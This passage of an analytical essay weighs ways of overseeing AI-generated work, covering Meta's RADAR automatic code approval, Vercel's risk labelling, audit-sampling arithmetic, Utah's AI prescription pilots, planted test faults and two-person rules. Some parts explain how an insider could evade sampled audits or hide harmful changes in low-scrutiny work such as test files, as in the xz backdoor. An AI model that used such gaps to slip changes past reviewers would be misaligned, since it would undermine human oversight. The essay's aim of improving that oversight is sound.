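For years only one or two people developed ingress-nginx, in the evenings and at weekends, according to the Kubernetes project's retirement announcement of November 2025. More volunteers had contributed over time, but the project lacked people who could take lasting responsibility for it. In March 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed serious flaws that could have let attackers take over whole Kubernetes installations. The maintainers fixed them, but some of the program's most flexible features had become security risks that such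 a small team could not realistically remove.

The maintainers had asked for help. In 2024 they announced that they planned to wind down ingress-nginx and develop a replacement, InGate, with other Kubernetes developers. Few people came forward, and InGate never became ready for general use. The Kubernetes project then set March 2026 as the end of all releases and security fixes for ingress-nginx, and recommended that users switch to alternatives. In January 2026 the project's governing committees estimated that about half of all "cloud native" systems used ingress-nginx.

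Existing copies would keep working after March, which made the danger easy to ignore. A company that did nothing would notice no difference until someone found a new flaw, and then nobody would be responsible for approving a fix. Companies could write their own fixes, and AI agents make that easier, but each would have to judge whether its fix was safe.

The maintainers failed to sustain review, but they told users months in advance that the work would stop. That was better than approving changes they had no time to read or handing control to the first stranger who offered to take over. The announcement forced thousands of companies into an unwanted and sometimes expensive move, but it also made visible a risk that rubber-stamping would have hidden.

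### How far the cases generalise

Case reports are good evidence that a mechanism is real. Before 2024, a maintainer might have thought it paranoid to worry that someone would do two years of useful work to gain control of a compression program. Case reports can also show how far harm spreads from one person, which is hard to estimate in advance. The inspector general could interview Dookhan's colleagues and trace her results through the courts, whereas a laboratory experiment on tired reviewers produces no later harm to trace.

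Case reports don't show how often approval fails, because journalists and investigators write about spectacular failures, not about a lone maintainer's uneventful year. Even a complete list of failures would have to be compared with how common it is for projects to depend on one person. Avelino and colleagues estimated that about a third of popular GitHub projects did. If a third of all serious failures happened in such projects, they would be no more prone to failure than the rest. If the share were two-thirds, they would fail at four times the rate of the others.

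A patient's complaint and leaked documents exposed PxDx, an engineer from another project found the xz backdoor, and users spotted the change to Grok. If an approver at xAI had stopped the Grok edit in May, the public would probably never have heard of it. Problems that insiders catch are therefore likely to be missing from the public record, so these cases are weak evidence that outsiders are better at finding problems.

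It's also hard to say whether more reviewers would have prevented any of these failures. The strongest case that they would have is ingress-nginx, whose maintainers said they needed more people. Collin needed help too, but the attacker gained access by offering it. Cigna could have divided its denials among more doctors and still let them sign without opening a file. More authorised reviewers at xAI would not have stopped someone who could bypass them all, and Dookhan's laboratory already had a second chemist on every sample.

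In each of those last three cases, another change looks more promising than adding approvers: showing Cigna's doctors the patient's records, making it technically impossible for one person to change Grok's prompt alone, and retesting some of Dookhan's samples. These proposals are easy to make in hindsight, but nobody knows how many sound claims, useful edits or correct drug tests the extra checks would have delayed for each failure they caught. Case reports can't answer this because they don't include a comparable company or laboratory that used the extra checks.

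## Trials of sampling and of sorting work by risk

When people can't read everything, an organisation can sort work by risk and let the safest part through unread. It can also re-examine a sample of work that has already gone through. Companies and regulators have tried both, and a few have published results.

### Automatic approval at Meta

The largest published trial comes from Meta. In one year, the amount of code in each change that a person merged there rose by 105.9%, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, mostly because of AI agents. If both figures describe the same changes, the amount of code each developer produced roughly tripled.

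Meta's response was RADAR, short for Risk Aware Diff Auto Review. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe how it works. A change goes through a series of filters, and if it fails any of them, it goes to a person:

1. Eligibility rules exclude open-source code, code covered by financial reporting law and anything that needs a special review. They also depend on who or what wrote the change.
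2. A machine-learned risk score ranks the change against others by how likely it is to cause an incident. Only changes below a set rank continue.
3. An AI reviewer reads the code and sorts each alteration into safe types, such as removing unused code, or risky ones, such as a security weakness. It must be at least 8 out of 10 confident that everything is safe.
4. Automatic checks, such as tests, must give acceptable results. RADAR can then merge the change without a human review.

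Many of the changes come from RACER, a Meta coding agent that works from prewritten instructions called runbooks. A runbook qualifies only if its changes have caused no incidents in the past 60 days and people have rarely reversed or rejected them. Each runbook also has a daily limit, which ranges from 10 to 2,000 changes. A person can still reject an agent's change during a short delay before the merge.

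The risk score comes from a version of Meta's language model Llama, trained to predict incidents. Meta first used it to let low-risk changes through during "code freezes", periods such as the holiday shopping season when some teams stopped most changes. In RADAR, a change from a trusted runbook qualifies if it ranks among the safest 50% of changes. Changes from most other automated sources must be among the safest 20%, and a change written by a person must normally be among the safest 5%. If a person's change passes, the author can merge it at once and have someone read it later. The later reading can be skipped if the change also passes a stricter check.

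By the time Adams and colleagues wrote their account, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The changes RADAR reviewed had a third of the reversal rate and a fiftieth of the incident rate of other changes.

These comparisons are weak evidence that automated review is safer than human review, because Meta selected low-risk changes for automated review. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the score flags the riskiest 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If 100 of 100,000 changes caused incidents, the 10,000 flagged changes would include 60 of them and the other 90,000 would include 40. Even if nobody reviewed either group, the unflagged changes would cause incidents at less than a thirteenth of the rate of the flagged ones. RADAR usually applies much stricter limits and also excludes sensitive code, so selection could explain most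 of the difference.

The rates may also understate RADAR's risk because Adams and colleagues calculate them from all the changes RADAR reviewed, and a change that nobody merges can't cause an incident. If the 203,570 changes that RADAR did not merge were all abandoned, the incident rate for the changes it did merge would be about one thirty-first of the rate for other changes, not one fiftieth. People probably merged many of those 203,570 changes, so the correction should be smaller.

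Experts at Meta examined the incidents and concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. That is more relevant than the raw rates, but the company's own staff made that judgement in hindsight. It is also hard to compare with ordinary review, since every incident caused by a human-reviewed change had also got past a human.

A fair test would send a random half of the changes RADAR had approved to human reviewers as well. If human review cut incidents from two to one per 10,000 changes, Meta would need about 235,000 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. RADAR handles up to 25,000 changes a day, so Meta could collect enough within a couple of months, but people would have to read 235,000 changes that RADAR was meant to handle without them. A trial that counted reversals instead of incidents could be much smaller because reversals are more common.

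### Who sets the limits

During the rollout, Meta relaxed one risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues write that this did not reduce safety, but the rates they give cover all 535,290 changes. To know whether the new limit was safe, Meta would have to look separately at the changes between the 25th and 50th percentiles, which would have gone to people under the old limit.

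Each organisation within Meta can set its own limits. One has effectively switched off the risk score for automated changes and relies on the AI reviewer, while a central team maintains the defaults for many others. Adams and colleagues don't say how many people can alter these settings. A busy reviewer who approves ten changes a day would need about ten working years to approve the 25,000 changes that RADAR can handle in one day. The people who set RADAR's limits therefore have far more influence than any reviewer.

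A runbook's clean record is also limited evidence that it is safe. If *n* changes have caused no incidents, the true rate could be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. A runbook with 1,000 merged changes and no incidents could therefore have a true rate of 0.3%, or six incidents a day at 2,000 changes a day. Meta would notice that quickly and could block the runbook, so the daily limits matter most for a new runbook with a short record.

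Sorting by risk may also affect who learns to review. Small, safe changes are good practice for newcomers, and a team that automates all of them leaves only the difficult ones, which it will probably give to its existing experts. Adams and colleagues think this loss of learning is acceptable for now, because the changes RADAR handles differ from those people usually review, but they think that could change as automation expands.

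### A closer comparison at Vercel

Vercel, a company that hosts websites and sells AI tools to developers, compared low-risk changes that people had reviewed with ones they hadn't. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* reports that people had approved 52% of pull requests without documenting anything, and had rubber-stamped 18% in under five minutes. The company then had a language model label every pull request as high or low risk. For the first few weeks the labels had no effect. Engineers could then see the labels and object, and finally an agent began approving the low-risk changes. Vercel had decided in advance to stop if engineers reversed more than 5.1% of changes, three times the usual rate.

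Among changes labelled low-risk, engineers reversed none of the 671 that skipped review and two of the 513 that people reviewed. This is a better comparison than Meta's because the same model had labelled both groups. But engineers chose which changes to have reviewed, and they may have chosen the ones they were unsure about. With only two reversals, the difference could also be due to chance. If review made no difference, both would have fallen in the reviewed group about 19% of the time. Vercel calculated that the true reversal rate for unreviewed changes could be as high as 0.6%, compared with the 0.39% observed for reviewed ones. Someone also has to notice a fault before reversing it, which may take longer if nobody read the change.

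The model rates 92% of security changes and 93% of changes affecting data integrity as high-risk, so about one in thirteen of these changes could skip human review unless another rule requires it. Vercel always requires a person to review changes to certain protected files and changes to 100 files or more.

Sorting seems to have helped with the remaining work. The average reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five, and people began reviewing large high-risk changes after 9 hours instead of 24.7. They raised security concerns in 27.2% of reviews of high-risk changes, up from 6.3%. This may be because they had more time or because the agent put a warning on each of those changes. Reviewers still rubber-stamped about 12% of high-risk changes, almost the same share as before. The only rollback after an incident was of a change that the model had labelled high-risk and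 a person had approved.

### What a sample can catch

Audit sampling means re-examining a chosen fraction of work that people or software have already approved. Suppose a company re-examines 5% of approvals, and re-examination finds 60% of the faults in them. The chance of catching any one bad approval is

0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03

or 3%. An insider who approves one piece of sabotage therefore has a 97% chance of escaping the audit. Someone who did this repeatedly would have about an even chance of being caught after 23 bad approvals. Even then the audit comes after the merge, when the harm may be done. The real odds are probably worse, because a saboteur tries to make the code look innocent.

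Sampling is much better at measuring a reviewer's usual work. Suppose 2% of the items a reviewer approves are faulty. Each re-examined item then has a 1.2% chance of revealing a fault, and the chance of finding at least one in *n* items is

1 − 0.988^n

This reaches 95% at about 250 items. At a sampling rate of 5%, the reviewer would have approved about 5,000 items by then.

One discovered fault doesn't show that a reviewer is careless, though. A better reviewer, with faults in only 0.5% of approvals, would have a 53% chance of the same result. To distinguish them, the company could re-examine 1,000 approvals from each reviewer and investigate anyone with seven or more discovered faults. This would flag the worse reviewer about 95% of the time and the better one about 3% of the time.

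Concentrated review makes this kind of measurement faster. If two people share 1,000 approvals a month, a 5% sample includes 25 of each person's approvals, and the company reaches 250 per person in ten months. If ten people share the work, the company checks the same number of approvals each month but takes more than four years to reach 250 per person.

Re-examination may find fewer than the assumed 60% of faults, because these faults have already escaped one reviewer. In the earlier example of easy and hard faults, each reviewer found 70% of all faults. But a second reviewer of the same kind would find only 30% of the faults the first one missed, because three-quarters of those were hard. An auditor with different skills or better tests should do better.

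A company can catch more of the dangerous faults without extra work by sampling risky items more heavily, as Anthropic does with Claude's automated approvals. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 monthly approvals are high-risk, and the company has time to re-examine 50 items:

| | Items re-examined in an even sample | Chance of catching one bad approval | Items re-examined in a weighted sample | Chance of catching one bad approval |
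|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 high-risk approvals | 5 | 3% | 40 | 24% |
| 900 low-risk approvals | 45 | 3% | 10 | 0.7% |

The chance of catching sabotage in high-risk work rises eightfold, although high-risk changes probably take longer to read. Re-examining all 100 of these changes would still catch only 60% of the sabotage. For something as serious as a payment system, the company would do better to require a second approval before merging a change.

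Weighting review by risk also lets attackers hide harmful changes in work that gets less scrutiny. Vercel's model classes tests as low-risk and Meta's AI reviewer counts added tests as a sign of safety, but the attacker in the xz case hid much of the backdoor in files that looked like test data. A company should therefore keep sampling its lowest-risk tier at random and keep secret which items it will choose.

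A weighted sample also needs a correction before it can measure overall quality. In the table, the company re-examined 40 of 100 high-risk items, so each fault found there represents 2.5 in that tier, while each fault found among the low-risk items represents 90. A manager who only counted the faults would conclude that almost all the problems were in high-risk work, even though a single fault found in low-risk work might mean there are dozens more.

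### Utah's schedule for AI prescriptions

A new AI system has no track record to justify reviewing only a small sample of its output, so Utah is reducing review in stages. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a state-authorised pilot in which its AI issues first prescriptions for acne creams and similar treatments. The patient answers questions and scans their face with a phone, and the AI proposes a treatment. According to Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, the pilot covers only mild to moderate acne and refers severe or complex cases to a doctor.

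ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's schedule for physician review. For the first 100 patients, two physicians must independently approve each prescription before the patient receives it. For patients 101 to 500, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the system has passed to a person. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

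The table gives the chance that physicians see at least one example of an error at each stage, depending on how common the error is. The figures for the last stage are based on an assumed 1,000 patients a month for nine months, about what remains of the one-year pilot after the minimum twelve weeks for the earlier stages.

| The error affects | First 100 patients | First 500 patients | 900 sampled from 9,000 later patients |
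|---|---|---|---|
| 1 patient in 20 | 99% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 patient in 100 | 63% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1 patient in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | 59% |

The first stage is good at finding common errors and can stop them before they reach a patient. The second can find less common ones, but the patient may already have used the treatment for a week. By the end of the third stage, an error affecting one patient in 1,000 would have reached about nine of the 9,000 later patients, with a 41% chance that none of those affected had been in the sample. The rule that physicians review every reported side effect makes the error more likely to be caught if it makes patients noticeably worse, but not if it just gives them a weak treatment.

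The targets are less strict than they appear. If physicians disagreed with 8% of the AI's prescriptions in the long run, the AI would still have an 18% chance of reaching 95% agreement on the first 100. By the rule of three, no serious adverse events among 500 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.6%. The physicians also see the AI's proposal before deciding, so automation bias may raise agreement. If a patient leaves an allergy out of the questionnaire, both the AI and the physicians will miss it.

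These weaknesses matter less for mild acne than they would for heart disease, and Utah has kept more control over the limits than Meta's reviewers have over theirs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from changing its safety protocol without the state's written agreement and from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm caused by the AI. It would also be sensible to return to full review for a time after any major update to the AI, because the reviews of the first 500 patients would have covered only the earlier version. An update that introduced an error in one prescription in 100 would affect about ten patients in its first month, and the sample would have a 37% chance of including none of them.

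Utah's earlier pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, shows that a state can be slow to relax review. After about three months, a medical practitioner still had to authorise every renewal, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic and the public had reported no serious safety incidents. The company rated the disagreements between its AI and clinicians by medical risk, and none was worse than "minor-to-moderate". These ratings are more informative than an agreement rate alone, since even with 95% agreement, a few of the remaining disagreements could be dangerous.

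Accounts of the Doctronic schedule differ on whether the first 250 reviews are counted in total or by drug class. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes immediate review for the first 250 patients and later review for the next 1,000. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes physicians checking the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. Counting by drug class is much safer, because the pilot covers 192 drugs and 250 patients in total might include hardly anyone taking the rarer ones, so an error confined to one of those could go unseen.

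Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah's whole approach is flawed. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) urges caution about letting software prescribe refills by itself. Sunil reports that Bressman and other experts want such systems to meet standards comparable to those for doctors, who train and are tested for years before they can prescribe. A staged pilot can replace some of that testing, but it can't cover situations that don't arise among the first few hundred patients.

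### Planted test items

Planting known faults, as suggested earlier for testing Anthropic's review agents, can also measure what people miss. For decades, airports have added false images of guns, knives and bombs to the X-rays of real bags. When a screener presses the button to report a threat, the machine shows whether it was planted. The false images also mean that screeners see threats more often, which should reduce the low-prevalence effect.

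The largest study of the method, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, covers almost 1.2 million planted images seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The machines added a threat image to 2.9% of bags. Screeners who found more of the planted images also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. This is the most important result, because earlier research cited in the paper found that about a third of planted images look unrealistic to screeners.

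About 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people and the rest was chance. Buser and colleagues consider that enough for a first indication, but recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, before a score affects someone's job. A standard formula predicts how reliability changes when a test becomes *k* times as long:

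new reliability = k × old reliability / (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

Under this formula, a reliability of 0.8 takes about 170 images and 0.9 takes about 390.

The images must also be hard enough to distinguish good screeners from mediocre ones, which a test that almost everyone passes can't do. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) compared screeners' scores on odd and even days. Among 333 people checking cabin bags, who found nearly all the planted threats, the correlation was only 0.33 after seven months. Among 74 people checking hold baggage with harder images, it was 0.70 after one month.

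Hofer and Schwaninger also found that the rate at which cabin screeners raised an alarm when there was no planted threat ranged from 0% to 19%. A screener who stopped every bag would find every planted threat but would be no use at an airport. A company that tests code reviewers should therefore also count how often they object to changes that have nothing wrong with them.

For code, a company could insert a realistic fault into a copy of a real change, send it to a reviewer as ordinary work, and have software block the merge if the reviewer approves it. If planted changes made up 3% of the workload, a reviewer with 500 changes a month would see 15 planted changes a month and reach 100 planted changes in about seven months. A reviewer with 100 changes a month would need almost three years. At 12 minutes each, 15 planted changes would also take up three hours of a reviewer's time a month.

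A fault in code is harder to fake than a gun in a suitcase, because it needs a believable purpose and must fit the surrounding code. A reviewer who recognises the tests may be careful only with them. AI can write such faults easily, but they may be kinds it already knows about. Planted faults also test a reviewer's skill but not their honesty, since a corrupt reviewer can reject every planted fault and still approve an accomplice's change.

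### Machine checks in place of reading

A machine can sometimes establish that work is correct without anyone reading all of it. The clearest case is a computer-checked proof. A mathematician or an AI writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. Barring a very unlikely fault in the checker or the computer, a proof that the kernel accepts shows that the theorem follows from its stated assumptions, even if the proof is a million lines long and nobody understands it.

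A person must still confirm that the formal statement matches what people intended. Suppose an AI writes a program to sort a list of numbers, along with a proof that the output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy that statement, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The statement also has to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. The reviewer should also check the definitions and any assumptions the author added, and confirm that the program the company releases is the one the proof describes.

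This can cut months of reading to an afternoon, but it makes any mistake in that afternoon's review more serious. If the only person who can read the formal statement gets it wrong, the machine will prove the wrong thing. Publishing the statement and proof helps because any outsider can rerun the checker without trusting the company's reviewers, and can concentrate on whether the statement is right.

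Meta uses a less rigorous version of the same idea. Some of its changes come from programs that apply a fixed rule throughout the code, such as replacing an old command with a new one. People approve the program once, and RADAR then accepts its changes without an AI reviewer reading each one. This works because the program follows the same rule every time. A language model's output can vary, so Adams and colleagues have RADAR check each model-written change separately.

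Most AI output has no complete formal specification to check it against. Software can confirm that a prescription is for an approved acne cream and doesn't conflict with an allergy the patient has listed, but it can't prove that the rash in the photograph is acne.

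## Trials of second reviewers, load balancing and rotation

Most AI output still needs a person's judgement, so an organisation has to decide how many people should review each item and who they should be. Meta has tested several approaches on its own engineers, and one has been tested in a Swedish trial involving more than 100,000 women.

### An extra reviewer for risky changes

Meta's RADAR system lets the company's safest code changes through without human review, and the company has also tried adding a reviewer to its riskiest ones. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-week randomised trial on 15,794 changes that Meta's risk score placed among the riskiest 5%.

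About half of the changes went through ordinary review. For the other half, software assigned an additional reviewer who had recently worked on the same files or with the same author. A warning appeared if the author tried to merge without approval from that reviewer or another highly recommended one. The author could bypass the warning by giving a reason, or clear it by adding a safe way to undo the change.

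With the extra reviewer and the warning, the share of changes that ended below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56%. This is a relative increase, so a share of 20% under ordinary review would rise to about 22%. Authors abandoned 13% more changes, and reviewers wrote 6% more comments. The time from submission to merging rose by only 0.45%.

The small delay is good for Meta, but it may also mean that little extra reviewing took place. Reviewers' total reading time rose by 0.97%, or about six seconds for a change that would otherwise get ten minutes. Either many of the additional reviewers barely looked, or they often replaced someone who would have reviewed the change anyway.

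The main result is also a prediction rather than a count of incidents. The risk model uses information about the change as well as the code itself, so an author can lower the score by fixing a fault, but perhaps also by describing the change better or splitting it in two. Paraspatki and colleagues acknowledge that a lower score may not mean fewer incidents.

The trial could have detected a fall in incidents only if they were common enough. If 1% of these risky changes caused an incident, about 4,700 changes in each group would have been enough to detect a halving of that rate, and the trial had more than 7,800. Detecting a 10% fall would take about 148,000 in each group, or nearly two years at the trial's pace. Meta could run the trial that long, but it would have to keep withholding the extra reviewer from half of its riskiest changes.

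The trial can't separate the effect of the reviewer from that of the warning, since each change got both or neither. Engineers had complained that the software often picked the wrong person, so Paraspatki and colleagues built a better recommender and compared it with the old one in a second trial, on 5,372 changes. The people the new one chose wrote 9.9% more comments and approved 7.8% more changes, and reviewers spent about 11% longer reading. But the share of changes that ended below the risk threshold did not measurably improve. Perhaps the warning caused much of the effect in the first trial by making authors more careful. The second trial was much smaller, though, and could have missed a modest benefit.

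The better recommender could also entrench existing reviewers. More than half of the score it learned to predict depends on how much a candidate has already worked with the author. Close collaborators are likely to understand the change, but they are also the most likely to give the author the benefit of the doubt. Paraspatki and colleagues warn that their measure may favour established reviewers over emerging experts.

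### Sharing the load

An earlier Meta trial tried to take work away from the busiest reviewers. When an engineer submits a change, Meta's software suggests five people to review it. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, changed the order of the five by adjusting each person's score for how much time they had spent reviewing in the past week:

adjusted score = original score / e^(0.1 × workload)

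Each extra unit of workload lowered a person's score by about 10%. The researchers first tested this on records of 1.2 million past changes. The person at the top of the new list had spent 73% less time reviewing than the person at the top of the old one.

They then ran a randomised trial with 28,000 authors, and the reduction was only 18%. Authors could still choose anyone, and they often passed over a less busy person who didn't know the code. The share of changes on which they picked the first person suggested fell from 30% to 20%. Workload did not fall significantly among the top three suggestions. The trial found no change in how long reviews took or how long reviewers spent reading.

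Meta adopted the new ranking, which helped somewhat and had few drawbacks. But the trial shows how hard it is to spread review only by suggesting reviewers, because authors have their own reasons for wanting a particular one. The software can't detect whether the reason is a good one, such as expertise, or a bad one, such as leniency.

Other companies have had mixed results. Microsoft's *WhoDo* describes a system that also steered work away from busy reviewers, and Rigby and colleagues report that it shortened reviews by 14% to 21%, depending on the project. Ericsson tested a similar system on 47 changes, found that it reduced neither delays nor workload, and decided not to use it.

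### Naming one person

Authors at Meta can also ask a whole team to review a change, for example when they don't know who is responsible for the code. Everyone on the team may then assume that someone else will review it. Psychologists call this the bystander effect, in which people are less likely to act when others could act instead.

Darley and Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968) reports an experiment in which students heard over an intercom what seemed to be someone having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. If five people each had an independent 31% chance of acting, the chance that at least one did would be 84%, so four more listeners would have added nothing to the chance of help.

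In a trial with 12,500 authors, Rigby and colleagues had software pick one of the three most suitable reviewers at random whenever an author had requested review only from a team. Changes spent 11.6% less time in review. Reviewers don't seem to have rushed, since they spent about as long reading each change as before. Changes that already had a named reviewer did not slow down, although one engineer had worried that the reviewers picked by the software would neglect their other work.

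The trial's result supports the argument that a few named approvers take more responsibility than a large group, but the trial measured speed, not how many faults people found. It also shows that each change can have one responsible person without the same person being responsible for every change. The software chose at random among three people, so the work could still spread across the team.

### One radiologist instead of two

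European breast-screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested whether AI could replace one of them in most cases. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two methods (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. The radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to read the image before turning on the AI's marks of possible cancers. A person decided whether to call each woman back for more tests.

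The final results came a year later in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The paper compared the numbers of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due. The number of these cancers is the best available measure of what screening missed. The table combines results from both papers with the case counts in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

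| | AI and usually one radiologist | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found by screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found by screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. The fall in interval cancers could be due to chance, because the data are compatible with a rate anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher than with two radiologists. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they could.

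Screening with AI found 76 more cancers but was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed within two years. Finding them early may still save lives, since most were small invasive cancers and the low-grade growths most likely to be harmless did not increase. But the rise in detection probably overstates how many dangerous cancers the second radiologist had been missing.

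The method may have worked partly because AI and radiologists miss different cancers. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, seven of 95 cancers appeared as an asymmetry or an unusually dense area. At least one radiologist reading first missed four of these, and the AI missed none. The numbers are tiny, but they fit the earlier finding that different methods of checking complement each other.

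The radiologists in MASAI also seem to have judged independently of the AI. They had instructions to call back any woman whose mammogram the AI ranked in roughly the riskiest 1%, unless it was obviously a false alarm, but they called back only 38.9% of these women. This doesn't rule out automation bias on the images the AI rated safe, which radiologists might have read less carefully.

MASAI is the best evidence so far that a second human reader is not always worth the time. It also gives some support to using small groups of experts, since only 16 radiologists took part and 11 of them normally read more than 5,000 examinations a year. But the same radiologists used both methods, so the trial didn't test whether a larger or smaller group would have done better.

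The result may not apply to code. As in the lung-scan experiment, the AI was not checking its own work. Cancers also aren't deliberately disguised, so the trial provides no evidence about sabotage by insiders. A company that used one reviewer for most of its changes might still catch as many honest mistakes but make sabotage much easier.

The Swedish researchers could also check their results. Biopsies confirmed the cancers that radiologists found, and two years of national follow-up revealed many they had missed. Few software companies trace faults back to individual reviews so thoroughly. Even in breast screening, the result applies to one AI product, used with one make of mammography machine in one part of Sweden. A radiologist still looked at every image, so MASAI is not evidence for letting the safest AI-written code through without a human reader.

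### Rotation to spread knowledge

Rotation means changing who reviews a given part of the work, either on a schedule or when too few people understand it. It can prepare the organisation for departures and bring fresh scrutiny, but each change replaces an experienced reviewer with one who still has to learn the work.

Researchers have studied the first benefit mainly by simulation. *Mitigating Turnover with Code Review Recommendation* (Mirsaeedi and Rigby, 2020) took the real history of several software projects and replaced some reviewers according to different rules. Anyone who wrote or reviewed a file counted as knowing it. The simulation tracked how many files were at risk because at most one current developer knew them.

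Always choosing the reviewer who had written most of the code increased the number of files at risk by up to 65%. Favouring people who would learn from the review and were likely to stay reduced that number by 29%, but lowered the expertise of reviewers by 26%. The best rule chose an expert when several people already knew the files, and a learner otherwise. It reduced the number of files at risk by 28% and raised expertise by 6%.

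Hajari and colleagues added workload to these simulations. In the projects they studied, about 20% of reviewers did 80% of the reviews. Their mixed rule reduced the concentration of work by 12% and the number of files at risk by 28%, while raising expertise by 3%. Just favouring the least busy people was worse, because it sent reviews to developers who soon left and took their new knowledge with them.

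A company could also keep the expert reviewer and add a learner. According to *The Cost vs the Benefit of Adding an Extra Code Reviewer*, doing this for every pull request containing files at risk would reduce the risk from departures by 82%, but 16.6% of all pull requests would need another reviewer. A more selective rule achieved about half that reduction (42%) with about a ninth of the extra reviews (1.9% of pull requests).

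These simulations assume that code authors accept the reviewer the software chooses, but many in Meta's load-balancing trial did not. Rigby and colleagues conclude that their trial casts doubt on Hajari and colleagues' results, because the usual experts may keep doing most of the reviews. A company could solve this by assigning reviewers instead of suggesting them.

The other weakness, which is harder to fix, is that even a rubber-stamped review counts as knowledge, as it does in a bus factor calculated from approval records. A company could therefore rotate its reviewers and still find, when the expert leaves, that nobody else can judge a difficult change. Asking the learner to explain the code, or to fix a fault in it, would be a better test than counting reviews.

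### Rotation to weaken personal ties

Accountants have much more experience of rotating people to keep them independent. When an accounting firm checks a company's books, one of its partners leads the audit and signs the result. A partner who works with the same managers for many years may come to trust them too much, or be reluctant to upset them. Many countries therefore make partners hand over to someone else after a fixed time, such as five years in China and the United States.

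In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (2014), Lennox, Wu and Zhang studied China's rotation rule using normally private data on the corrections that auditors required companies to make to their accounts before publishing them. Auditors required corrections more often in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first year.

The increase in the new partner's first year suggests that a new reviewer helps. The increase in the departing partner's last year is more interesting, because that partner had the same knowledge and personal ties as the year before. The difference was that a successor would soon look at the work. A code reviewer who knows that someone else will take over next month may also be more careful, whether or not the successor finds anything.

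By contrast, a later American study, *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021), used data from the US audit regulator and found no sign that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed. It also found little benefit from a fresh look after five years. Audits took more hours early in a partner's time with a client, which gives some idea of how much work it takes to learn a new client's business. The results from the two countries may differ because American firms prepare for handovers more carefully, or because ties between partners and clients matter more in China.

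The case for rotation is therefore stronger where reviewers have ties that could bias them than where the main difficulty is learning enough to review well. An audit firm depends on fees from the company it checks, and WISeR's contractors depend on savings from the treatments they refuse. A software engineer has less to gain from approving a colleague's code, and a new reviewer may need months to understand the system. Rotating code reviewers every few weeks would probably do more harm than good.

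Rotation limits the damage a corrupt reviewer can do, because they lose control at the next handover, but every handover is another chance to appoint someone corrupt. The xz attacker gained control through such a handover.

A company can keep some experience when it rotates reviewers by staggering the changes. For example, two people could review each sensitive part of the code for two years each, with one of them replaced every year. The one who stays always has a year's experience, and no two people work together for longer than a year. This costs more than relying on one expert, so it makes most sense for systems such as payments, where either a sudden departure or collusion between reviewers could be disastrous.

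### Rules that require two people

The US military's two-person rule requires two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon or its critical parts. Each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In underground missile control centres, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, on switches too far apart for one person to reach both.

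The requirement that both people understand the task is easy to overlook. Many companies would accept a second approval from any engineer with the right permissions, even one who has never worked on that part of the code. That person could stop an obviously improper change but not a subtle one.

The nuclear two-person rule mainly guards against one person acting without authority. It doesn't give the crew a vote on whether an attack is wise, and it doesn't apply to the order itself, which the US president can give alone. Anthropic's rule that two people approve access to a model's weights has a similar limit.

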